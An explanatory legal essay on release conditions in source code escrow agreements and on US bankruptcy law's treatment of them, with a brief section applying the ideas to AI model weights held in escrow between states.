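# Release conditions in source code escrow: what courts enforce, and what this implies for AI weights held in escrow between states

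## How source code escrow works

Source code escrow is for customers who depend on software they cannot repair. The vendor leaves a copy of the program's source code, the version that programmers write and change, with a third party. The third party keeps it secret and releases it to the customer only if a stated event occurs, such as the vendor's insolvency or its failure to maintain the program. In Britain the practice goes back to the National Computing Centre, a not-for-profit body set up in 1966 to represent computer users. NIPC Law's *An Escrow Case at Last* reports that the Centre's legal adviser, John Morris, persuaded it to offer one of the country's first escrow services. The service became the Centre's main source of income and moved to a separate company, the NCC Group, in 1999. *An Escrow Case at Last* noted in 2015 that NCC's agreements had changed little in thirty years, and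 that courts in common-law countries had decided very few cases about them.

### Source code and object code

Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. A compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that a computer's processor executes. Customers normally receive only the object code. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* (2007), compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to its recipe. A diner cannot work out the recipe from the meal, but any skilled chef with the recipe can cook the dish again.

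A customer with only object code can run the program but cannot, for practical purposes, change it. In an English case about a film-streaming platform, Wolfgang Emmerich, a professor of distributed computing at University College London, gave expert evidence that the only commercially realistic way to modify the software was to edit the source code and recompile it. Mrs Justice Rose (2015) noted that the vendor did not challenge this evidence. The customer therefore has to rely on the vendor to fix defects or add functions.

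Vendors have good reasons to withhold source code. Object code hides the design from competitors, and Raymond adds that withholding the source costs less than suing people who copy it. It also protects the vendor's income from repairs. The law firm Pinsent Masons, in a guide to UK practice, notes that maintenance, upgrades and custom changes often earn the vendor more than the original licence did.

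The source text is rarely enough by itself, because a programmer who has never seen the code also needs the documentation, the build tools and a list of outside components. The parties in the streaming case therefore defined "source code" to include all the technical information necessary to use, reproduce, modify and enhance the software. The *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), from the Californian escrow company SourceFile, requires the vendor to warrant that a reasonably skilled programmer could understand, maintain and correct the software from the deposit without help.

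### Three parties and two documents

The vendor who places the material in escrow is the depositor, the customer who may receive it is the beneficiary, and the neutral third party who holds it is the escrow agent. According to a practice note by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, the agent typically resists any liability for releasing the code. When many customers license the same program, the agent can sign one agreement with the vendor, which each customer joins by signing a short confirmation.

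Two contracts govern the arrangement. The vendor and the customer sign a licence or services agreement, which sets out what the software must do, who maintains it and whether the vendor has to make a deposit. The vendor, the customer and the escrow agent all sign the escrow agreement, which specifies what the agent must hold and when to release it.

The streaming case shows that an escrow agreement can differ from the main contract. FilmFlex, which supplied films on demand to companies such as Virgin Media, signed a master services agreement with its developer, Piksel, on 21 June 2012. Piksel agreed to deposit the code with NCC within 60 days of the agreement's start if FilmFlex asked and paid for it. Piksel signed the escrow agreement in late August, and FilmFlex and NCC signed on 22 November. The terms were largely NCC's standard ones, and the parties left in provisions for an owner who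 is an individual or a partnership, though Piksel was a company. The escrow agreement and the services agreement listed different events for releasing the code, and the two companies later went to court over the difference.

American forms link the escrow agreement to the licence more deliberately. Those used by SourceFile and Iron Mountain, another escrow agent, both describe the agreement as "supplementary" to the licence, a term taken from section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code. That provision, added in 1988, lets a licensee keep its rights to intellectual property when a bankrupt licensor or its trustee abandons the licence.

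### One deposit, from signature to release request

Iron Mountain's 2016 standard form is a convenient example to follow stage by stage. Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) had an unsigned copy among its papers when it reviewed a software licence and maintenance contract between IGT Global Solutions and the state, which was acting for the video gaming division of its police. In that copy, IGT is the depositor and the beneficiary's name is blank.

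When the parties sign the agreement, Iron Mountain opens an account. It charges $2,575 once, then $1,150 a year for the account and $850 a year for the beneficiary. The depositor and the beneficiary each name one person who can give binding instructions on their behalf. IGT, the depositor, then sends the first deposit with a form that describes the media, the number of files and any encryption. If it has encrypted the files, it must also supply the keys and decryption tools.

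Iron Mountain looks over the material, compares it with the description, tells IGT of any mismatch and notifies the beneficiary of what it has accepted. It has no duty to check further and accepts no responsibility for whether the deposit is complete, accurate or functional. A beneficiary who wants to know must order verification, which tests whether the deposit is complete and current and can be built into working software. The price list begins at $2,750 for a check that the files are readable, with a listing and a virus scan. For $5,250, Iron Mountain identifies what a rebuild would require. At negotiated prices, it will also compile the code, compare the result with the program the customer runs, or install the whole application and test it.

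A deposit goes out of date as the software changes. Under the Iron Mountain form, the licence sets how often the vendor must update the deposit, and the agent has no duty to chase a late deposit or warn the beneficiary about one. For $450 a year, the agent will remind the depositor at least every six months and tell the beneficiary the date of the last deposit. Some escrow contracts set the timetable themselves. SourceFile's depositors had 30 days from each new version, and Piksel had to update after every material change and at least once every three months. For hosted software, which runs on the vendor's servers, Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* offers scheduled uploads from the vendor's code repositories. Under this template, the vendor must also report new passwords and encryption keys, changes to the build tools, and changes in the names and contact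 details of the staff who know how the product works.

The escrow can also end while the customer still needs it. Iron Mountain's agreement renews automatically each year, but Iron Mountain may end it if undisputed fees remain unpaid 30 days after a warning. Any party may prevent this by paying the overdue fees. After the first year, Iron Mountain can also withdraw on 60 days' notice, and the material goes back to the vendor unless the vendor and customer jointly choose a new agent.

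If the vendor stops maintaining the software, the beneficiary can send the escrow agent, Iron Mountain, a written request based on one of the release conditions, the events that entitle it to the deposit. Iron Mountain forwards the request to the vendor within five business days. The vendor can stop the release by sending contrary instructions, a written statement that no release condition has occurred or that it has fixed the problem. If the vendor does not object in time, Iron Mountain may release the code. Iron Mountain does not have to check whether either side is telling the truth, and its liability for most claims is limited to one year's fees. The beneficiary receives a copy of the code but does not own it. It may use the code only to continue exercising its rights under the licence, and it must keep the code secret.

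### What each side fears

A depositor's first concern is protecting its trade secrets, as the FilmFlex dispute shows. In May 2014 Vubiquity, which Piksel described as a direct competitor, bought FilmFlex. That autumn FilmFlex asked for the source code, and then sought a court order sending it to Aditi, another developer, for an assessment. Piksel's chief technical officer, Mark Christie, objected that Aditi would see how Piksel had built the module that decides whether a viewer may watch a given film, which was the product of ten years' work for many customers. He argued that Aditi could not later "unlearn" it and that no court could police what Aditi did with the knowledge. Barling (2014), in *Filmflex Movies Ltd v Piksel Ltd*, also records the reply from FilmFlex's side that such modules are commonplace and that Aditi would already have built its own. Christie was resisting an order, so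 he had reason to overstate the secret's importance. Still, if code contains a real secret, a court order to return the disc would not remove what engineers had learned from reading it.

Licensors also worry that licensees will use escrow to pressure them. Raymond, who once worked as a contracts specialist for an escrow supplier, reports that licensees often do see it as leverage when they are unhappy with support. A licensee can request release with little effort, but the licensor must then formally deny the claim and may have to arbitrate, even if the complaint is only about slow repairs.

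The beneficiary fears being left with software it cannot maintain or adapt. FilmFlex told the court that Virgin Media, the source of about 90 per cent of its revenue, wanted viewers to be able to buy films as well as rent them. Without the source code, FilmFlex said, it could not even judge whether the platform would support the new function, and Virgin might turn to a competitor. Piksel answered that most of the Virgin revenue came from supplying the films and had little to do with the platform. Piksel was in business throughout, but its relationship with FilmFlex had changed. The two companies had worked together since 2007, and within months of the takeover each regarded the other as a rival.

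A mistaken release does its damage at once and cannot be reversed, whereas a mistaken refusal does damage that grows with delay and sometimes ends when a court or arbitrator corrects it. Vendors therefore want doubtful cases to end in refusal, while customers want release. Bargaining power largely decides who gets their way, and whether there is an escrow at all. Raymond found that small developers dealing with large customers were the most likely to accept escrow. Pinsent Masons expects escrow for custom software or where the fees are substantial, and doubts that Microsoft would ever agree to it for its off-the-shelf products.

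### The vocabulary of a US bankruptcy

The vendor's insolvency is the classic reason for an escrow, and it is also when the parties have the least control over how their contract is carried out. For example, a US software company might file for bankruptcy while an escrow agent holds its source code.

From that moment the company's property forms the *estate*, which is gathered for its creditors. The U.S. Courts' *Bankruptcy Basics Glossary* defines the estate as every legal or equitable interest the company has in property, even property someone else holds, so it may include the deposit in the vault. The *trustee* runs the estate, chiefly for the benefit of unsecured creditors, who have no claim on particular assets. In many reorganisations the court appoints no outsider and the company's own management exercises the same powers, so "trustee" here includes that management.

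The filing also triggers the *automatic stay*, which bans lawsuits and collection against the company and any act to obtain or control the estate's property. Raymond quotes two practitioners, Philip Warden and Joseph Mansour, who described the effect on escrow in 1986, before Congress passed section 365(n). They said that if the deposit belonged to the estate, the customer could not get it from the agent, and the agent might even have to give it back.

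An *executory contract* is one under which both sides still have duties to perform. Courts had treated software licences as executory by the 1980s, because the customer must keep the vendor's secrets and the vendor must keep maintaining the software. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the trustee may choose *assumption*, which means keeping the contract and performing it, or *rejection*, which means ceasing to perform. Either choice needs the court's approval, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executory Contracts in Bankruptcy*. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that rejection in general has the same effect as a breach of contract outside bankruptcy and cannot rescind rights the contract has already granted, according to the summary in SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*. The customer does lose the vendor's future work, above all maintenance, and receives a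 claim for damages against a company that cannot pay its debts.

An *ipso facto clause* (Latin for "by the fact itself") changes the parties' rights because one of them becomes insolvent or files for bankruptcy. Section 365(e) of the Bankruptcy Code makes such clauses in executory contracts unenforceable, with limited exceptions. Lawyers in the 1980s therefore advised customers to name the failure they feared, such as an end to maintenance, and to leave the word "bankruptcy" out of their release conditions. Iron Mountain's 2016 form still includes the word in its release conditions.

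### Model weights

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them, along with suitable software and enough computing power, can run the model without its developer. Many users never hold the weights and instead send requests over the internet to the developer's machines. A customer with object code can keep running a program after the vendor has gone, but a government that relies on remote access to another country's model loses it as soon as the developer, or the developer's government, cuts the connection. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states whose members could use a shared model remotely. Members may want the weights themselves, and the proposal allows for secure transfer to licensed bodies in each country. The state that gives up a copy has Piksel's worry on a larger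 scale. One proposal in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is to confine weights to a few sites so that inspectors can monitor how the model is run. Those sites would need extremely strong security, and security that can withstand the most capable states could take many years to build. Weight escrow would be a compromise between remote access and handing over a copy, in which a third party would hold the weights and release them to another state on stated conditions. Escrow might serve a different purpose between adversaries. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list escrow mechanisms among the more speculative ways in which the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

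## The release conditions that contracts contain

A weight escrow would need a written list of the events that entitle the other state to the weights. Software lawyers have drafted such lists for decades, and the lists have hardly changed. Meeting materials from the American Corporate Counsel Association (1999) gave five triggers: an uncured material default by the licensor, a takeover, bankruptcy, an end to support, and the end of the business. Kilpatrick Townsend's 2023 practice note covers all five and adds the sale of the vendor's rights and layoffs of staff who build or support the software.

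The wording of a release condition is enough to work out what the customer would have to prove, who could see that fact, and where the condition would misfire. It isn't enough to tell whether the condition works once the vendor contests it, or whether any customer has ever invoked it and won. Even a condition found in dozens of contracts may be there only because it came with the escrow agent's form.

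### Insolvency

In March 1992 a committee of the American Bar Association produced a working draft of model software licence provisions, which Raymond quotes. The association never endorsed it. Under the draft, the customer may receive the source code permanently if the vendor "files a petition for protection under the Bankruptcy Code of the United States". This is the easiest release condition to prove, because a petition is a court record that the customer can copy and send to the agent. The draft also covers a vendor that becomes insolvent without filing, or admits that it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. Without such an admission, the proof of insolvency is in the vendor's accounts, and the vendor learns of the problem before the customer does and has strong reason to hide it.

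A three-party escrow agreement published on Contracts Finder, the UK government's procurement site, relies mostly on formal steps to trigger release. The conditions are met if a court orders the winding up of the vendor, its shareholders resolve to wind it up, someone appoints a liquidator, administrator or receiver, or equivalent proceedings take place abroad. A "compromise or arrangement with creditors" also counts, and this condition is looser. Read literally, it might cover a vendor that has renegotiated a bank loan while its programmers carry on as before. If the vendor is a partnership, one partner's personal bankruptcy is enough.

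Some drafters use accounting language instead. One clause on Law Insider, a website that collects wording from real contracts, allows release on "Failure of the Depositor to function as a going concern". An auditor can doubt a company's survival long before it closes, or give it a clean audit soon before it collapses, so the two sides could argue about whose judgement counts. *Investing in business continuity* (2000), an article from the Society for Computers and Law, mentions a more precise test, a minimum balance of unrestricted cash, though the customer would still depend on the vendor to report the figure.

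Insolvency is a poor proxy for the loss of support that the customer fears. A vendor may answer support calls throughout a bankruptcy reorganisation, or neglect a product for two years without ever filing. In the United States, the customer may also be unable to enforce a release condition triggered by the bankruptcy itself. Raymond suggests that some vendors may want bankruptcy as the only release condition for that reason, and because a company in liquidation has less use for its secrets.

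### Failure to maintain

When California's courts buy software, their contracts provide for release if the contractor "materially breaches any of its obligations to provide maintenance and support services", in the wording that Law Insider reproduces. This condition is much closer to what the customer actually worries about. The customer sees the failure directly, in unanswered requests and missing fixes, and the vendor has its own log of those requests, but the escrow agent sees neither the failure nor the log.

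The parties will argue over whether the shortfall is serious enough to be material, which depends on what the vendor promised. If the licence promises only "reasonable efforts" and sets no response times, a vendor that takes three months to fix a serious fault may not be in breach.

A vendor can also stop maintaining a program without any breach, by letting a yearly support contract run out or by ending the contract with the agreed notice. The SCL article covers this case with wording for a supplier that "discontinues providing maintenance and support services for any reason", so the customer needs to prove only that support has stopped. Overly and Karlyn's checklist of terms to negotiate, *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, also lists an end to support separately from breach of the licence.

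A customer that stops buying maintenance can lose this protection. The Bar Association draft allowed release only for events during the "Maintenance Period", so a customer that had stopped buying support would have had no claim, even if the vendor then went bankrupt. The Contracts Finder agreement requires an officer of the customer to swear that the licence and any relevant maintenance agreement remained in force up to the event.

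### A discontinued product or business

A condition that the vendor "ceases business" is easy to prove when a company has closed its offices or left the register. The condition is not met when a vendor with twelve products drops the one the customer uses, moves the engineers to other work and keeps trading, even though the customer loses support just as it would if the company had closed.

The Contracts Finder agreement deals with this by also allowing release when the vendor gives up "the part of its business which relates to the Escrow Materials". That should cover a dropped product, at least if the vendor ran it as a recognisable line of business. But the vendor could argue that this part of its business continues because the same team now sells a successor program. Kilpatrick Townsend's version applies when the vendor discontinues sales, licences or support of the software itself. This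 clearly covers a dropped product, but it may also cover a vendor that has stopped selling to new customers while still supporting existing ones.

Vendors usually announce the end of a product, but a small vendor may stop operating without notice, leaving customers to infer this from several signs. *What you Need to Know about the Software Escrow Release Process* (2021), a guide from the escrow agent Escode, gives the hypothetical example of a customer whose developer misses a third consecutive delivery. The website is down, the phone line is busy, and calls to the sales representative go to voicemail. The customer is sure of the cause only when the owner admits by email that the company is going bankrupt.

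Conditions about staff are meant to give earlier warning. Kilpatrick Townsend lists the layoff of a significant part of the development or support team, and the SCL article lists the loss of named managers or engineers. The vendor knows about these changes immediately, but the customer may find out only when a familiar engineer stops replying. Because people also leave healthy companies, such a condition needs to require that the loss threaten the vendor's ability to perform, as the SCL article's does.

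### Material breach

Under the Contracts Finder agreement, the customer may also claim the code when the vendor "is in material breach of its obligations under the relevant Licence Agreement" and has not fixed the breach. A breach by the vendor's agent, parent or subsidiary counts too. This is the broadest of the common conditions and the hardest to prove, because "material breach" is a legal conclusion. Both sides can agree on every fact and still dispute whether a breach was material, until an expert, an arbitrator or a court decides.

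Some contracts are broader still. The Law Insider clause that mentions a going concern also lists "Depositor's breach of the license agreement", without the word "material" and without any time to cure. Read literally, it would allow release over a late report. Raymond mentions a possible condition that would be met if the customer alone determined that its continued use of the software was under reasonable threat, so the customer would have to prove almost nothing. Kilpatrick Townsend advises vendors to agree to release only for material, uncured breaches of duties that affect the customer's ability to use the software. Without that last limit, a vendor could have its source code released for breaking an unrelated promise, even if the program works perfectly.

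Breach conditions depend on a second document, the licence, and the two can become inconsistent, as they did between FilmFlex and Piksel. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014), a law firm's advice to customers, recommends checking that the vendor's escrow agreement matches the release events negotiated in the main contract. The parties to a services agreement involving Bottomline Technologies solved the problem more simply. They replaced the escrow form's own list of release conditions with a reference to a section of the services agreement, so there is only one list.

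### Assignment and change of control

A vendor may sell the program to a company that the customer has never dealt with. Under the Contracts Finder agreement, the customer can obtain the code if the vendor "assigns its rights to the Intellectual Property Rights in the Escrow Materials" and the buyer does not, within 60 days, take over the escrow agreement or offer a new one with substantially similar protection and no significant extra cost. The customer loses this ground for release if it does not accept such an offer within 30 days.

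The 60 days start when all the parties know of the assignment. A sale of intellectual property is a private contract, so a customer may not hear of it for a year, in which case the 60 days start only then. This protects the customer from a secret sale, but the clause has no effect until the customer learns of it.

An assignment clause can miss a takeover. When a buyer acquires the vendor's shares, the vendor still owns the program and has assigned nothing. The SCL article therefore lists change of control separately, along with acquisition by a competitor. A public takeover is easy to observe, but the condition may apply when nothing has gone wrong, because a richer owner may support the software better than the old one did. It also makes the vendor harder to sell, since a buyer would be paying for secrets that customers could immediately request. Kilpatrick Townsend's condition on the transfer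 of rights applies only if the transfer stops the vendor from performing, but the firm's change-of-control condition has no such limit.

None of these lists protects the vendor when a rival buys the customer, which Piksel said had happened to it. Under the Contracts Finder agreement, the vendor can end the escrow only with the customer's written consent.

### Grace and cure periods

Most contracts give the vendor some time before the customer can collect the source code. These periods are not comparable, because they start from different events and allow the vendor to do different things. The California figures in the table come from the courts' release clause quoted above and from the *Standard Agreement*, a contract form used by the Judicial Council of California, which sets policy for the state's courts.

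| Text | What starts the period | Length | What the period allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar Association draft, quoted by Raymond | Creditors file a bankruptcy petition against the vendor | 60 days | A court may dismiss the petition |
| Judicial Council of California, definition of "Default" | Notice of a breach | 10 days | The vendor may cure the breach |
| Judicial Council of California, same definition | Creditors file a bankruptcy petition | None | |
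| California courts' release clause | Material breach of maintenance duties | None in the condition itself | |
| Kilpatrick Townsend, usual practice | A release condition occurs | 30 days | The vendor may cure it |
| Contracts Finder | The agent sends the vendor the customer's claim | 14 days | The vendor may object or document a cure |

The 60 days in the Bar Association draft protect a vendor from a creditor who files too hastily or out of spite, but they may leave the customer for two months with software that nobody is repairing. The Contracts Finder agreement needs no such period, because its winding-up condition is met only once a court has considered the petition and made an order. The agreement's 14 days come after the customer has claimed the code, so they serve a different purpose from the 60 days.

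Other texts are vaguer. Overly and Karlyn refer to bankruptcy proceedings "that remain undismissed" without giving a number of days, so a customer could argue that a petition qualifies the day after filing. The Law Insider clause on going concerns covers a vendor "subject to voluntary or involuntary bankruptcy". Under that clause, one creditor's petition would immediately support a release request, and the vendor could not truthfully object that the condition had not occurred.

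California's Judicial Council puts its ten-day cure period in its general definition of default, and the period does not apply if the Council thinks the breach incurable. The release condition on maintenance does not use the word "Default", so a vendor would have to persuade someone that the cure period applies there too. The word "materially" in that condition gives the vendor some protection, since a fault repaired within a week will rarely amount to a material breach.

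The vendor and the customer may disagree about whether a cure has worked. In a contract involving a company called Softsense, reproduced in Law Insider's *Common use of Software Source Code Clause in Contracts*, the customer must cooperate with the vendor's reasonable requests during the cure period. The vendor then sends the escrow agent a "Cure Notice" if it believes in good faith that it has corrected the problem. The agent has no means of testing the repair.

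### From request to release

Suppose a customer sends the agent a written request on Monday 2 March 2026. Under the usual procedure, an agent with the common limit of five business days must notify the vendor by Monday 9 March. Under Iron Mountain's wording on Law Insider, the vendor then has ten business days from the mailing of the notice, which is until Monday 23 March if the agent mails it on 9 March.

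During that period, the vendor can send contrary instructions or agree to the release. If it does neither, Escode releases the material automatically when the period ends, so an uncontested release takes about three weeks.

Ten business days is a negotiated period. Law Insider's *Common use of Contrary Instructions Clause in Contracts* compares 23 contracts based on the form of the escrow agent DSI, though a few companies appear more than once. The form gives the vendor 30 calendar days to object, which in the example would run until 8 April. Eleven of the contracts give ten business days instead, and others give 15 or 20.

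The date from which the period runs matters as much as its length. Under DSI's form, it runs from the day the agent mails the notice. In one contract involving the travel company Orbitz, it runs from the day the vendor receives the notice. If that vendor has closed its office, nobody may ever receive the notice, and the customer could wait indefinitely in the very situation the escrow was meant to cover. If the period runs from mailing, a vendor that is still in business may have its source code released because its named contact has left and nobody opened the letter. The Contracts Finder agreement also counts from despatch, but reduces this risk by requiring a courier or another form of guaranteed delivery.

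Unpaid fees can prevent a release. Escode will not fulfil a request until it has received all its fees. Under the Iron Mountain form in the papers of the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget, the agent owes no services while undisputed fees are outstanding. A clause that Law Insider lists in 20 contracts makes the vendor responsible for the cost of the escrow. A customer with that clause may find that its failing vendor stopped paying months ago, and will then have to pay the arrears itself.

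Objecting is easy for the vendor, because DSI's form does not require evidence with the contrary instructions. Once the vendor objects, the agent holds the deposit until the parties give joint instructions, the dispute procedure ends or a court makes an order. The form sets no time limit for this.

The Contracts Finder agreement is stricter with both sides, especially the customer. An officer of the customer must swear a declaration of the facts and attach supporting documents. The vendor responds with a signed counter-notice that "in their view" no release event has occurred, and needs documents only if it claims to have fixed the problem. The customer then has 90 days after the counter-notice is sent to ask for an independent expert, or it loses the right to release for that event.

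The expert stage is meant to be quick. Both sides have five working days to send their submissions, and the expert should decide within 14 days of the referral or as soon as practicable afterwards. The decision binds both sides unless it contains a manifest error, and the losing side pays the expert. If the customer wins, the agent has authority to release the code within five working days. If everyone is prompt and nobody objects to the choice of expert, a contested release could take five or six weeks from the original claim.

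Under this agreement, a customer can also lose the deposit by failing to claim it. If the agent discovers that a release event has occurred and the customer has not made a claim, the agent may end the escrow on 30 days' notice and then destroy the deposit.

### Demand release

Contrary instructions delay the release, and the delay hurts the customer. While the dispute continues, the vendor keeps its source code secret and nobody fixes the customer's software. The vendor may have to pay for lawyers and perhaps an expert, but it can gain by objecting even when its case is weak, especially if the customer needs a repair within days.

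Demand release reverses this. As Raymond describes it, the agent hands over the source code as soon as the customer asserts that a release condition has occurred, and the vendor must seek a remedy afterwards. Law Insider's *Release of Deposit Material Sample Clauses* includes a slightly milder clause, under which the agent delivers the material three business days after the customer has certified its claim and the vendor has received notice, unless a court forbids it. The vendor therefore has three business days to find a lawyer, prepare evidence and persuade a judge. After that, further delay hurts the vendor, because the customer already has the code.

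A customer with a weak case can exploit demand release just as a vendor with a weak case can exploit contrary instructions. Raymond suggests that a vendor which has to accept demand release should insist on notice and time to cure before the condition takes effect, which restores some of the delay that contrary instructions would give it. The SCL article advises customers who accept contrary instructions to limit the vendor's objections to genuine disputes, raised on a reasonable basis and in good faith. Kilpatrick Townsend suggests shorter response times for critical software, immediate access in cases such as the vendor's bad faith or bankruptcy, and a right to go straight to court when the software needs urgent maintenance.

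### A licence without an escrow agent

The Auditable Commercial License (2026), a template published by the Estonian company MarketAlly, uses no escrow agent. Customers receive the source code at the start and may read, run and modify it internally, but may not redistribute it or offer it as a hosted service. Each version automatically moves to the Apache License 2.0 four years after its release. Apache is an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

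A "Continuity Event" brings that date forward. According to the publisher's summary, the event may be the vendor's bankruptcy, its abandonment of the product, or 180 days of silence. Every version current at the time then changes to the Apache licence thirty days later. Customers don't have to send a request or pay an agent, and there is no deposit that could go out of date.

The customer already has the code, so a Continuity Event changes only what the customer may do with it. This solves the problem of a deposit that turns out to be missing files, because the customer can examine the source from the first day. The arrangement is much less attractive to a vendor with secrets to protect, because every customer sees the source and, after a Continuity Event, the vendor's competitors may use it as well.

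A vendor's silence is a useful release condition because the customer can observe it without the vendor's help. But it is slow, since the 180 days and the further 30 add up to about seven months, compared with three weeks for an uncontested escrow request. The summary does not specify what would break the silence, so a vendor might claim that one automated email was enough.

No third party decides whether the event has happened. A company that starts selling the code, believing that the Apache licence now applies, risks a court later disagreeing. A US vendor's trustee might also challenge the bankruptcy trigger, as it might challenge the same words in an escrow agreement. The publisher warns that lawyers have not reviewed the licence in every jurisdiction and advises users to have an attorney evaluate it first.

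## What US bankruptcy law does to a release condition

A customer can prove that a release condition has occurred and still not get the source code if the vendor is in bankruptcy in the United States. From the day of the filing, the Bankruptcy Code overrides some contract terms and protects others. Congress added the protection for software customers in 1988 in response to a dispute about a metal-coating process.

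### The Lubrizol decision

Richmond Metal Finishers owned the process and licensed it to Lubrizol Enterprises in July 1982. The licence was nonexclusive, so Richmond could also license other companies, but it promised not to give them better terms, according to Quimbee's *Lubrizol Enterprises v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, a case brief for law students. About a year later Richmond filed for reorganisation and asked for permission to reject the licence. The House Judiciary Committee's *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property Amendments* (1988) explains that Richmond expected to earn more by selling or licensing the process free of Lubrizol's terms.

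In *Lubrizol Enterprises, Inc. v. Richmond Metal Finishers, Inc.* (1985), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed a district judge who had sided with Lubrizol. The court first asked whether the licence was executory, meaning that both sides still had important duties to perform. It found that it was, because Lubrizol had to pay royalties, report its sales and keep accounts, while Richmond had to report new licences and lawsuits and lower Lubrizol's royalty if anyone else got a better rate. The court then asked whether rejecting the licence would benefit Richmond, the bankrupt company. It accepted Richmond's own business judgment that it would, since nobody had shown bad faith or a gross abuse of discretion.

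Neither question concerned the harm to Lubrizol, which lost the right to use the process and kept only a claim for damages. That claim would normally be worth the same few cents on the dollar as any other unsecured claim. The judges treated rejection as more drastic than an ordinary breach, a view the Supreme Court ruled against in 2019. They conceded that their decision could have "a general chilling effect" on dealings with companies in financial trouble, but said Congress had written special protections for tenants and union members and none for technology licensees.

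Other courts gave licensees more protection. In the *Petur* case of 1983, a bankruptcy judge in Washington state refused to approve a rejection that would have put the licensee out of business and brought the creditors little. In 1987, a federal judge in Massachusetts ordered a similar weighing of harms. A customer signing a licence in those years could not know which approach a court would take.

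Source code escrow was little help against this risk. Conley and Bryan (1985), in *Software Escrow in Bankruptcy*, pointed out that the licence for the object code was as vulnerable as the escrow. If the trustee rejected that licence, the customer could no longer lawfully run the program, so it would have no use for the source code to repair it.

### The 1988 Act

In August 1987, Senators Dennis DeConcini and Howell Heflin introduced a bill to protect licensees. The Senate Judiciary Committee reported in *Intellectual Property Bankruptcy Protection Act* (1988) that companies which would once have accepted a licence were now demanding outright ownership of the technology. This hurt inventors, who either gave up their stake or took a lower price to cover the buyer's risk. The House Judiciary Committee agreed that the problem was serious, but it disliked adding another special exception to section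 365 and said it would prefer to rework the whole section.

*Public Law 100-506* (1988) added subsection (n) to section 365 for bankruptcies that began on or after 18 October 1988. The House had passed its own bill, then adopted the Senate's instead. Representative Don Edwards told the House that the two bills were identical apart from minor differences in numbering, and that the House committee's report applied equally to both.

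Both reports are therefore useful guides to what Congress meant, but the Senate committee was commenting on an earlier draft. For example, that draft required a licensee who kept its rights to make "all payments" connected with them, while the final Act requires only "royalty payments". The words that matter most for escrow did not change.

The Act also defined intellectual property. The definition, now in section 101(35A) of the Code, covers:

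- trade secrets
- inventions, processes, designs and plants protected by patent law
- patent applications
- plant varieties
- works of authorship protected by copyright
- mask works, the layouts of computer chips

Congress left trademarks off the list, and each item on it counts only "to the extent protected by applicable nonbankruptcy law". Source code usually qualifies as both a work of authorship and a trade secret. It is less clear whether the weights of an AI model fit any item.

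### Keeping the licence after rejection

Section 365(n) applies when the trustee rejects an executory contract under which the bankrupt company is the licensor. The House committee stressed that the Act doesn't change the test for an executory contract. An ordinary software licence with maintenance will usually meet that test, and the law firm Skadden (2010) notes that duties to pay royalties or to indemnify the other side can also count toward meeting it. A fully paid licence with no support may fail the test, but then the trustee has no executory contract to reject.

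After rejection, paragraph (1) gives the customer a choice. It can treat the contract as over, if the rejection is a serious enough breach to justify that, and claim damages, which was the only option Lubrizol had. The customer can instead keep its rights to the intellectual property for the rest of the contract, plus any extension it could have claimed without the vendor's consent.

The U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 365* limits the second option to the customer's rights "as such rights existed immediately before the case commenced". The customer can enforce an exclusive licence but cannot otherwise compel the vendor to perform. Maintenance, training and new versions therefore end, and the customer keeps the program as it stood on the day of the filing.

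The customer's rights under "any agreement supplementary to such contract" also survive. The subsection does not mention escrow, but the Senate committee's explanation is the best evidence that Congress had it in mind. The committee described a licensor that supplies a product and agrees to release the secret information behind it only if the licensor becomes unable or unwilling to continue. The licensor deposits that information with a third party, under a document separate from the licence. The committee said the word "supplementary" was meant to cover this arrangement, and that the licensee keeps its rights under the escrow agreement even if the trustee rejects that agreement too. This is why the SourceFile and Iron Mountain forms describe themselves as supplementary to the licence.

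The customer's rights extend to any "embodiment" of the intellectual property, meaning a physical or electronic form of it. The committee gave source code as an example, and said that the parties must have agreed on access before the filing and that the material must have existed on the filing date. If the vendor writes a fix a week after filing, the customer has no claim to it under section 365(n), even if the escrow agreement requires regular updates.

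The law is less clear on how much of the surrounding material counts as an embodiment. The Commerce Department's general counsel, Robert Brumley, suggested in a letter to the committee that the term should cover tangible materials without which the licensee could not use its licence. On that reading, an embodiment of a process would include the technical data needed to operate it but not the factory. Build scripts and documentation would probably qualify too. But this was one department's suggestion, and Congress did not define the term. An escrow agreement can avoid the dispute by listing the files by name.

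### Royalties and the trustee's duties

Under paragraph (2), the trustee must let the customer use the rights it has kept. In return, the customer must pay all royalties due for the rest of the contract. It also gives up any right of set-off, which would let it deduct what the vendor owes it, and any claim under section 503(b) arising from its performance of the contract. Section 503(b) claims rank ahead of ordinary creditors' claims.

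Suppose a customer pays a royalty of $120,000 a year and spends $50,000 on a contractor to fix a fault that the vendor should have repaired. The customer must still pay the full $120,000. It can claim the $50,000 as damages, but if unsecured creditors receive ten cents on the dollar, it will recover $5,000. The Senate committee called this a compromise, because the vendor might need the royalties to reorganise.

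Many software contracts charge a single fee for both the licence and support. If the whole fee counts as a royalty, the customer pays for maintenance it no longer receives. The House committee told courts to look at the substance of a payment instead of its label, and gave payments based on use or on a percentage of sales as examples of royalties. It also said that a customer should not remain bound by duties so closely tied to those the vendor has abandoned that enforcing them would be unfair. A customer could use that passage to resist paying for support, but this will be easier if the contract prices support separately.

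Under paragraph (3), if the customer asks in writing, the trustee must hand over any intellectual property that the trustee holds, to the extent that the licence or the supplementary agreement provides for it. This may help a customer whose escrow deposit is incomplete. If the contract entitles the customer to the missing files, and they were on the vendor's servers on the day of the filing, the customer can ask the trustee for them.

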